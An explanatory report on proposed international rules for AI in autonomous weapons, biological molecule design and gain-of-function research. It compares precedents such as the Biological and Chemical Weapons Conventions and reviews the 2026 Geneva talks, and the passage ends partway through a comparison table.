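# International standards for AI in defence, biology and gain-of-function research, and the difficulty of agreeing them with China

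## What would an international standard on these uses of AI cover?

Governments, scientists and companies have proposed international rules for several dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals deal with weapons and military command. Others deal with biology, where AI models can now help design molecules, or with research that makes pathogens (disease-causing organisms) more dangerous. No single agreement covers all of these uses, and the proposals differ in what they would limit, whom they would bind and how firmly.

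A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is the clearest military case. Once a person switches it on, it selects a target and attacks without anyone's approval. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of targets, so the operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The term excludes a drone whose remote pilot decides on each strike, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. States still dispute the exact definition, but a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that meets in Geneva has worked from a provisional one. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

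Research on snakebite is a harmless example from biology. Cobras and their relatives kill partly with small proteins that attack the nerves. *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, by Vázquez Torres, Benard Valle and colleagues, describes using a biological AI model (one trained on biological data, such as protein sequences) to design new proteins that stick to these toxins and disable them. The model starts with a random scatter of building blocks around a chosen part of the toxin, then removes the disorder step by step until a folded protein fits against it. The team tested 44 designs against one toxin in the laboratory, and only one worked, weakly. After another round of design, the best candidate held the toxin around a thousand times more tightly, and it kept mice alive through a lethal dose when the team mixed it with the toxin beforehand. People still had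 to turn the designs into synthetic DNA and test them in a laboratory, and many of the proposed rules would apply at that step.

An experiment on a pathogen can also begin on a computer. *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution* describes a method for anticipating how the virus behind COVID-19 might change to escape antibodies. The researchers designed 83 versions of the virus's spike protein and found that these resisted antibodies about as well as real variants that emerged up to a year later. The aim was to let vaccine developers test their products against variants that did not exist yet. The study produced synthetic proteins, whereas altering a pathogen itself would be gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The disputed part of that field makes pathogens more dangerous.

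AI can also carry out some of the experiments it plans. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. They were on cheaper ways to make proteins, not on pathogens. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports this result along with experts' caution that such laboratories automate particular routines and cannot yet do the range of work a human researcher does.

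### What kinds of rule count as a "standard"?

People use the word "standard" for several instruments, which bind different parties. A treaty binds only the states that join it. It reaches companies and individuals only when their government passes a law to carry it out. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works through protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), by Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, calls for a further protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Treaties are slow to make, and under the CCW's consensus rule a single objecting state can block a text that most others want.

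Governments that cannot agree on a treaty often settle for a political declaration, a public commitment without legal force. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described a commitment of this kind after the American and Chinese presidents met in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said in one interview both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover a single drone strike, while the second might not. A political commitment can leave that difference unresolved, but the drafters of a treaty would have to settle it.

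A technical standard describes how to do a task, so that different organisations do it alike and outsiders can check the result. Companies follow it by choice or because a law, contract or funder requires it. Synthesis screening, for example, means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA and the customers who place them. Two countries could both require it and still flag very different orders, because screening methods differ. A screening program may look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but NTI's review cites analysts who doubt that this will suffice once AI tools can produce designs that match no watchlist. The review also reports proposals to explore screening by function.

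Governments could also agree on what their national laws should contain, and each pass its own. These laws would bind companies, laboratories and individuals directly, but each would stop at the border, so a customer refused by one supplier could try another abroad. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and NTI took this approach in a joint statement on biosecurity, which came out of Track II dialogue (talks between experts who do not speak for their governments). They called for mandatory screening of orders and customers "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". In the United States, however, screening by DNA suppliers is still voluntary. A 2024 federal framework placed screening requirements on recipients of federal research money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*,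 and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require DNA suppliers to screen.

The least demanding option is an incident-notification agreement, in which governments promise to tell each other when something goes wrong but accept no limits on weapons or research. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported a plan for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Only the two governments would have a duty to report, but the agreement would work poorly unless companies and laboratories first reported incidents to their own governments, which can pass on only what they know.

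The table shows where each use stood at the end of November 2026.

| Use of AI | What a rule would limit | Whose conduct | Main forum | Binding rule today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and military command | Weapons that target people or act unpredictably; major operations that begin without a human decision | States and their armed forces | The CCW in Geneva | No dedicated rule; international humanitarian law applies |
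| Design of biological molecules | Sales of made-to-order DNA without screening; open access to the riskiest models | AI companies, DNA suppliers, laboratories and individual customers | National legislatures, with expert talks between countries | The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons; no treaty deals specifically with biological AI models |
| Gain-of-function research | Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, including those that AI helped to plan | Researchers, their institutions and their funders | National governments, chiefly as funders of research | No dedicated treaty; the United States prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous category |

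No dedicated rule covers autonomous weapons yet, but international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, already obliges the user of any weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a binding instrument that would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and confine the others to targets that are military by their nature. The experts in Geneva have adopted a set of elements for an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations (2026) meeting record. In November the CCW's member states gave the experts two more years to turn those elements into an instrument and recommend a legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

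### Why does dual use make the rules hard to write?

Knowledge, tools and materials are dual-use if they can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Most of biology is dual-use. The software behind the snakebite work is a general tool for fitting one protein to another, and in December 2025 its makers released a faster, open-source version, which they cannot withdraw. Scientists have also used AI models to design entirely new viruses. These infect bacteria, not people, but *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research institute RAND, treats the result as a warning. Its guest, the biologist Steph Guerra, also hopes that the same family of tools will speed up cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

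A ban on the tool would therefore also stop its use in medicine. Drafters have looked for something else to regulate, but each option has a weakness. One option is to regulate purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 does. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but leaves peaceful work on the same organisms lawful. However, outsiders cannot see what purpose the work serves. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American national security laboratory, whose participants found little to distinguish defensive research, such as vaccine development, from weapons research.

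A standard could also regulate the outcome of the work. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) withholds federal money from experiments that would make a biological agent more dangerous in defined ways. Because outcomes are uncertain beforehand, the policy also covers work with a "substantial risk" of such an outcome, and someone has to judge that risk. The policy mostly leaves in silico research, which is done entirely by computer, outside the prohibition, but it applies once a researcher proposes to make or modify the resulting agent.

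Rules can also depend on who the user is. Synthesis screening checks the customers who buy DNA, and in April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, only to organisations in its trusted access programme. These checks let people who pass them keep using the technology for peaceful purposes. They don't stop a user who already has a downloadable model, or a state that can make its own DNA.

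Military AI also has a dual-use problem. The same sensors and much of the same software can help a pilot recognise a target or let a weapon attack it without human help. The two uses can look identical to outsiders, and Anews notes that public information does not always show how far a human took part in a given attack. A limit on autonomous weapons therefore has to govern how forces use a machine as well as what they buy.

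### Who has to be restrained?

Rules on weapons and command restrain states. A government that accepts a limit gives up a possible advantage, so it will want to know that its rivals have given up the same. Most of the biological proposals also aim at non-state actors, such as terrorists, criminals or lone individuals, who would ignore a treaty. A government can reach these people only through its own laws and through the companies and laboratories whose goods they would need. It also gives up little by stopping them. The Chinese and American experts' joint statement builds on the two countries' shared interest in doing so, with the misuse of biology by non-state actors as its first priority.

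How much AI adds to that danger is less certain than the proposals sometimes imply. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, joined scientists in an open letter asking US lawmakers for mandatory DNA screening and record-keeping. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes their warning that the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from "bad actors" may "meaningfully erode". Participants in the Livermore workshop were more sceptical. They thought that almost no terrorist organisation wants such a weapon, because an attack that isn't noticed at once or can't be attributed brings a political group little attention. Small apocalyptic sects might want one but lack the resources, and the participants doubted that AI could replace the many skills involved.

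Experiments so far have had mixed results. NTI's review describes a randomised trial in which AI help made no statistically significant difference to novices doing hands-on laboratory work, and another study that found it helped substantially with tasks done on a computer. The trial reflects the models of mid-2025. By April 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic rated their newest models as a meaningful help to users with some technical background, though not as equal to an expert in designing novel catastrophic weapons. The case for acting now rests more on this growth in capability than on proof that amateurs can build a weapon.

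Gain-of-function rules restrain a different group, trained scientists who mostly have legitimate aims but whose work might cause an accident or give others a dangerous result. The threat of losing funding is an effective way to restrain them. Under the US policy, a researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But this threat works only on those who take federal money. The government strongly encourages institutions without federal funds to follow equivalent procedures, and hints that refusal may count against them later. It concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research by American entities will need further legislation.

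These groups partly overlap. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain autonomous weapons that target people, so a military rule may one day need to control sales as well. In biology, conversely, a DNA screening law that stops a terrorist does not stop a secret state programme. Buchanan and colleagues report the view that governments should keep the BWC and add several other arrangements, each addressing one part of the problem.

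China's participation matters for all three uses, because a rule without China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers and a large supplier of biotechnology. NTI judged in spring 2026 that Chinese AI models had become increasingly competitive and that American export controls on advanced hardware had done little to slow AI development abroad. The technology company ByteDance has expanded its work on AI for biology, and Shanghai's Zhangjiang science hub brings together molecular design, synthesis, and cell and animal studies in one place. The Livermore workshop found that China had both strong capacities and a strategy in biotechnology, while the United States had only the capacities.

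## What did earlier arms control and biosecurity agreements achieve?

For more than a century, states have agreed to limit dangerous technology, much of which also had peaceful uses. Some agreements eliminated whole stockpiles of weapons, while another banned a weapon that one of its founding members kept building in secret. Their success has depended a good deal on how much they let governments see of each other's activities.

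### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germs in war but left states free to make and store them. The BWC of 1972 bans making and storing them too. Its first article covers biological agents and toxins of any origin if their type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article lists no organisms, and Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that this purpose test makes the treaty future-proof. The ban would already cover a pathogen designed with AI for hostile use.

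Proving a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is hard because the accuser has to show intent. Members have also disagreed about what the treaty covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest on its fields from an aircraft, and in later meetings Denmark and the Netherlands said that the BWC does not cover insects. In 2022 Russia took claims of American-backed weapons work in Ukraine to the UN Security Council, where other members dismissed them as disinformation. The BWC has no inspectors to investigate such claims. A suspicious member can only consult the state it suspects or complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its allies may hold a veto.

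The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention saw little to inspect, because the United States had promised to get rid of its biological arsenal and no other government said it had one. But the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that formally looked after the treaty, had a weapons programme and expanded it after joining. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Solid evidence came only when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

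Members then tried to add a way to verify that states comply. The Ad Hoc Group began negotiations in 1995, and by 2001 its chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise text for a binding protocol. Each state would declare the facilities that mattered most. A new organisation would visit some of these at random, query gaps in the declarations and investigate suspected violations. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had endorsed the text as the basis for a deal when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it on 25 July 2001. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called this a "double rejection" because Washington also refused any further effort to negotiate such an agreement.

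In the full speech, which appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001), Mahley mainly argued that inspections designed for chemical weapons do not suit biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which have recognisable equipment because the materials are toxic and corrosive. But almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample from an almost arbitrary list of sites, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and decided that even these would not give reliable answers. The visits could also expose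 defensive research and trade secrets, since even the layout of a production line can reveal how a company gets its advantage.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered the speech point by point. The protocol asked for only the most relevant facilities, not every capable one, and national surveys put these at 30 to 50 in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. They also thought Mahley had made the wrong comparison, because without the protocol governments would have to rely on press reports, intelligence estimates and the voluntary information that members had promised each other since 1986, which was patchy. Washington had earlier supported such measures, proposing a binding regime with short-notice visits in 1994 and co-signing a paper in 1998 that called for declarations, visits and investigations. Two weeks before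 the speech, James Leonard, a former American ambassador, had told a congressional subcommittee that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by finishing the protocol (International Information Programs, 2001).

The critics were right about the American record and the alternative, but their figures are less convincing on detection. A list of 50 facilities is manageable because it leaves out most places where weapons work could happen, and a government with a secret programme would use one of the unlisted places. The protocol would have been most useful after an event like the one at Sverdlovsk, when other states would have had a legal right to ask for an investigation. It might have failed even without American opposition. Mahley quoted other delegations that still wanted to delete the protections for trade secrets and dissolve the groups through which Western states coordinate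 export controls. The ban itself still applies to every member, and a working group has been discussing verification again since 2023.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, also defines weapons by their purpose. Any chemical intended as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. But it adds lists of chemicals, specified quantities and a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

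Its three lists, called "schedules", are ordered roughly by commercial use and relevance to warfare, according to the UK government (2016). Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have few other uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A company must declare its work with a listed chemical above a yearly threshold, and it becomes liable to routine inspection above a higher one. As a rule of thumb, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

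| Category | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

On a routine visit, inspectors check that the plant's declaration is accurate and that its activities comply with the treaty. Visits last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and up to 24 at a Schedule 3 plant, and neither has to accept more than two a year. These limits made inspection tolerable for an industry worried about its secrets. Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the CWC's thresholds exempt small plants from declaration, which weakens part of Mahley's case. He had praised the treaty for requiring declarations from every relevant chemical plant.

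The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has been very good at removing weapons that governments admit to having. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). To find weapons that a government hides, any member can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Gade (2013), who spent nearly a decade as a chief inspector, calls challenge inspection the most significant part of the treaty.

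No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for one. A likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused. Members have preferred improvised missions, including some in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In May 2025, 51 member states had yet to name an airport or other entry point for inspectors, which a challenge inspection would need.

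Syria has been the hardest test of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, but chemical attacks continued. After an attack on Douma in April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead. The Syrian government fell in December 2024, and its successor has cooperated. In January 2026, more than a decade after Syria's first declaration, the new government let inspectors visit a military base holding undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons, the OPCW (2026) reported. In March, a UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred sites beyond those Syria had declared may have been involved in the old programme, according to Rev's *UN Security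 Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

A limit is easiest to apply when anyone with the right data can calculate whether a product exceeds it. Seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to coordinate their export controls. Their main limit covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. Members apply a strong presumption of refusal to exports that reach this limit, but are free to sell some products below it. An exporter can't avoid the limit by advertising a shorter range, because the calculation accounts for how much farther a missile could fly with a lighter load.

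The Missile Technology Control Regime is a political arrangement with no inspectors. It restrains only exports, so members keep their own missiles, and states outside it, such as North Korea, have built and sold theirs. Its range and payload threshold still suits ballistic missiles, but it came to cover large surveillance drones that few people would compare with a nuclear missile. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat the slower drones as less sensitive. So even a clear physical measure needed a new interpretation after three decades, once people were using the technology for other purposes.

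### Agreements that manage accidents

Some agreements are meant to stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war, without limiting weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next year the two governments set up the "hotline", a teleprinter link. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When American aircraft took off to help a ship under attack, Washington told Moscow where they were going and why. The link gave neither side a military advantage, and each side revealed only what it chose to send.

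The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their warships had shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and it forbids them to aim guns or missile launchers at the other side in mock attacks. It doesn't limit the number of ships or what they carry. Each side had its own sailors to protect, and officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints, even when relations were at their worst in the 1980s. Crews could also see a violation as it happened. A rule that an AI-controlled vessel must keep its distance would have the same advantage, because the other crew could judge the vessel's conduct without knowing anything about its software.

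The International Health Regulations of 2005 impose a duty to report, which is harder to enforce. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. An outbreak qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, or other countries might restrict travel or trade. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. China's slow reporting of SARS in 2003 strongly influenced the rules.

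COVID-19 was the largest test of the International Health Regulations. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff noticed a statement about unexplained pneumonia on the Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked China for details the next day and got a reply on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome some days before it became public on 11 January, and officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. The regulations contain no penalty for delay, and the WHO could not enter Wuhan without China's permission.

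A government that reports promptly may also suffer for it. When South Africa announced the omicron variant in November 2021, other countries quickly cut off flights. In 2001, Pearson and colleagues had warned that a duty to report outbreaks could damage health monitoring if a weapons body used the reports to look for treaty violations, because governments share such information only when they trust that they won't be penalised. An agreement to report AI incidents would face the same difficulty if each report gave other countries a reason to impose sanctions.

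### Why do some technologies resist arms control?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the American political scientists Vaynman and Volpe looked for a pattern in this history by studying 24 kinds of weapon technology, some of them in more than one period. They start from the premise that a government accepts a limit only if it can detect cheating by others and can let others inspect it without revealing unrelated secrets.

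Detection is harder when outsiders struggle to tell military from civilian uses. They can tell them apart more easily if the military version looks different, is developed separately, operates in different places and takes a long time to convert from a civilian product. The risk of disclosure depends on what Vaynman and Volpe call integration, meaning how many tasks the technology performs in the armed forces and the economy, and how cheap it is to adopt. For example, an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships can learn about many other vessels.

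Rockets show the effect of the first test, whether military and civilian uses can be told apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military rockets were in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Each side could now tell them apart on its own, and the two countries agreed limits without inspections. Civilian and military nuclear work is hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn few other secrets, and states have let them in.

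Arms control is hardest in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where outsiders cannot tell military from civilian uses and inspections would reveal too much. Anti-satellite weapons were in this zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and the United States thought Soviet inspections would endanger military and commercial secrets. Three rounds of talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe also place biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. They treat the BWC as an exception that fits their theory, because states agreed on a ban but not on any way to verify it.

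Vaynman and Volpe's ratings don't explain why chemical weapons have an inspectorate and biological weapons don't. They rate both chemical and modern biological weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian products, little used by armed forces and deeply built into the civilian economy, yet they place chemical weapons outside the dead zone. Mahley's point about a limited number of recognisable plants explains some of the difference. Politics probably explains more, because by 1993 Washington and Moscow both wanted to get rid of their old chemical stockpiles. The two tests identify obstacles to agreement but don't determine the outcome, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves deny that technology decides everything.

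Autonomous weapons do badly on both tests. Vaynman and Volpe place drones from 2006 onward in the dead zone, and autonomy makes detection harder. A software update could overnight turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own target. To detect the change, an inspector would have to read the code, which might also reveal how other weapons find their targets. One way around this is to ban a narrow design. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not those that measure distance or guide bombs. The Red Cross has similarly proposed banning autonomous weapons designed to target people, but what such a weapon attacks may depend on software that outsiders can't see.

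Peaceful and harmful uses of biological AI models are harder to tell apart than those of almost any technology in Vaynman and Volpe's study. The same model may be able to design both an antivenom and something harmful, without modification. Drug companies have also built such models into their research, and an inspector with access to a model or its training data would see valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe excluded tools that help to make weapons but are not weapons themselves, so their findings apply here by analogy. If the analogy holds, a treaty limiting who may possess these models is unlikely to succeed, and governments would do better to control a later step that leaves physical evidence, such as an order for DNA.

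How easily pathogen research could be inspected depends on how broadly a rule defines it. Biotechnology as a whole runs through medicine, farming and industry, but experiments that make dangerous pathogens more dangerous are a small speciality, and much of that work takes place in a limited number of high-security laboratories. A rule for these experiments alone might resemble nuclear inspection, because inspectors could visit a few sites without touring the pharmaceutical industry. However, some of these laboratories do the defensive work that governments guard most closely. A state could also cheat by moving the work to an ordinary building, since a microbe can be grown from a trace, whereas a bomb programme needs large amounts of rare material. Inspections would therefore reassure others about the declared laboratories but reveal little about hidden ones.

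Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement does, because other governments can observe what a machine does without inspecting it. But governments can then respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a near-collision between ships but would be a poor way to control a pathogen that spreads.

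### Is an agreement on AI and biological weapons premature?

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, thinks so, mainly for political reasons. In an essay for CEPA, an American policy institute, he writes that current calls for an agreement express "emotion and concern" and are not an effective proposal. In his view, governments negotiate seriously when they share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree they must act on it. He sees neither condition today. China believes it can manage the risk without slowing down, Russia's thinking is unclear, and the US administration prefers to discuss trade. He would also keep the number of participants small.

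Lewis considers two forms of agreement. In the first, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders would promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, which he thinks unlikely for now. The second would set performance thresholds, as the missile regime does, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose thresholds that would last. He adds that a government may propose limits that suit itself, and that China did this in talks on conventional arms. He would rather amend existing agreements than write a new one for AI.

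The precedents partly support Lewis on shared danger. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement both followed frightening encounters, but no such scare preceded the BWC. President Richard Nixon had given up the American biological programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it, and a government gives up little by promising not to build a weapon it doesn't want. Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. If he is right, governments would lose little by promising not to develop them with AI. This reasoning is risky, however, because the Soviet Union made the same promise when it signed the BWC and did want the weapons.

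His account of political will needs some revision. Since he wrote, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and in November their presidents discussed human control over military AI. Neither step deals with biological weapons, but they suggest that the two governments will now discuss AI risks at the highest level, which he had doubted. The history is mixed on the number of participants. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the BWC, and others then joined, but the CWC came out of a much larger negotiation and now has 193 members.

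Lewis's point about thresholds is right for some kinds of agreement but not others. The BWC has no thresholds. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, doesn't depend on a performance limit either, and the health regulations use four questions rather than a number of cases. Governments need thresholds when an official must decide whether to approve an export or an inspector must decide which factory to visit. They can make a political promise or set up a hotline without thresholds.

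A threshold also does not have to be permanent if the agreement includes a way to change it. In 2019, after an attack in England with a Novichok nerve agent, the CWC's members added chemicals from that family to Schedule 1. The purpose test already banned their use as weapons, so members could extend declarations and inspections to them without renegotiating the ban. An agreement on AI could combine a lasting prohibition with technical limits that its members review every few years, although they would have to agree on each change.

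Lewis's preferred remedy, amending an existing agreement, would add little to the BWC's prohibition, which already covers weapons designed with AI. The treaty lacks a means of checking compliance, and its members spent six and a half years negotiating one before the talks collapsed in 2001. Using an existing agreement would save them from arguing again about what to ban, but they would still have to settle who may inspect a laboratory and what the inspectors may see.

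## Where do the talks on autonomous weapons stand?

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years without agreeing on a binding rule. They now have a shared description of these weapons and two more years to write an instrument, but they still disagree about whether it should be legally binding. The talks cover only weapons, and governments have dealt with nuclear command and other military uses of AI in separate summit declarations.

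### The two-tier proposal

Most states that want new rules would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armed forces use the rest. The ban would cover weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Many states would also ban weapons that are not under "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters broadly mean that a person understands what the weapon will attack and can limit or stop it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018. In 2023 he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 against autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war, according to the UN disarmament office's overview, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

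All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to rules on their targets, the area they search, how long they search it and how closely someone supervises them. An officer checks for civilians before launching a weapon, but a road that is empty at noon may have a bus on it an hour later. A smaller area and a shorter search make it more likely that the officer's judgement still holds when the weapon strikes. Limiting the targets makes the weapon less likely to mistake something civilian for something military, and supervision gives a person the chance to correct a mistake.

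Part of the ban would only repeat existing humanitarian law. Governments disagree mainly about whether to go further, for example by banning weapons that target people or specifying how much control a commander must keep.

### What did the experts adopt in September 2026?

The Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days over three years before it adopted its elements for an instrument on 4 September. Paragraph 25 of the group's report, where the elements begin, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, and so cause loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

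According to a UN transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the wording a few hours before the group adopted it by consensus. He said it classifies systems by what they can do, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or main function. A weapon designed to destroy radar stations would therefore count if it could also kill their crews.

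The description excludes attacks in which people have chosen the specific target, or group of targets, and the timing. In den Bosch said a group of targets means one that the planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they give the weapon only a category, such as "tanks", and it selects which tanks to attack, it still counts as autonomous.

An earlier draft had required the parts of the system to be "functionally integrated". In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase means much the same. Aurel Sari, a legal scholar, disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. Sari argues that under the new wording each of these could count as part of an autonomous weapon because it might contribute to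 an attack. Armed forces might then have to do legal reviews of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon, and it is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

The remaining elements concern conduct. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a detailed account on a Japanese news site, lists the main ones. Armed forces should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should set suitable limits on the types of target and on the operation's scale, duration and area, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Responsibility for an attack cannot pass from people to a machine.

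Many delegations had wanted a stronger text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. However, in den Bosch told a later meeting that the elements still require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects.

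Some governments also agreed to the text only on their own reading of it, so the consensus does not show that all states understood it in the same way. Türkiye, for example, put on record that the word "must" in the elements restates each state's existing duties and creates no new ones. It denied that "control and human judgement" means constant direct control, and it opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

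### What happened at the November conference?

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 members willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Human Rights Watch put the number at 70 in September, a majority of the 128 members. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But a majority cannot open negotiations under the consensus rule.

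Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining questions during the negotiation instead of discussing them again first. The United States had proposed a non-binding document, which the experts would take up to five years to write. The table, based on the comparison by 日本時事新聞, shows how the outcome fell between the proposals.

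| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new, binding protocol | Draft for the members' meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
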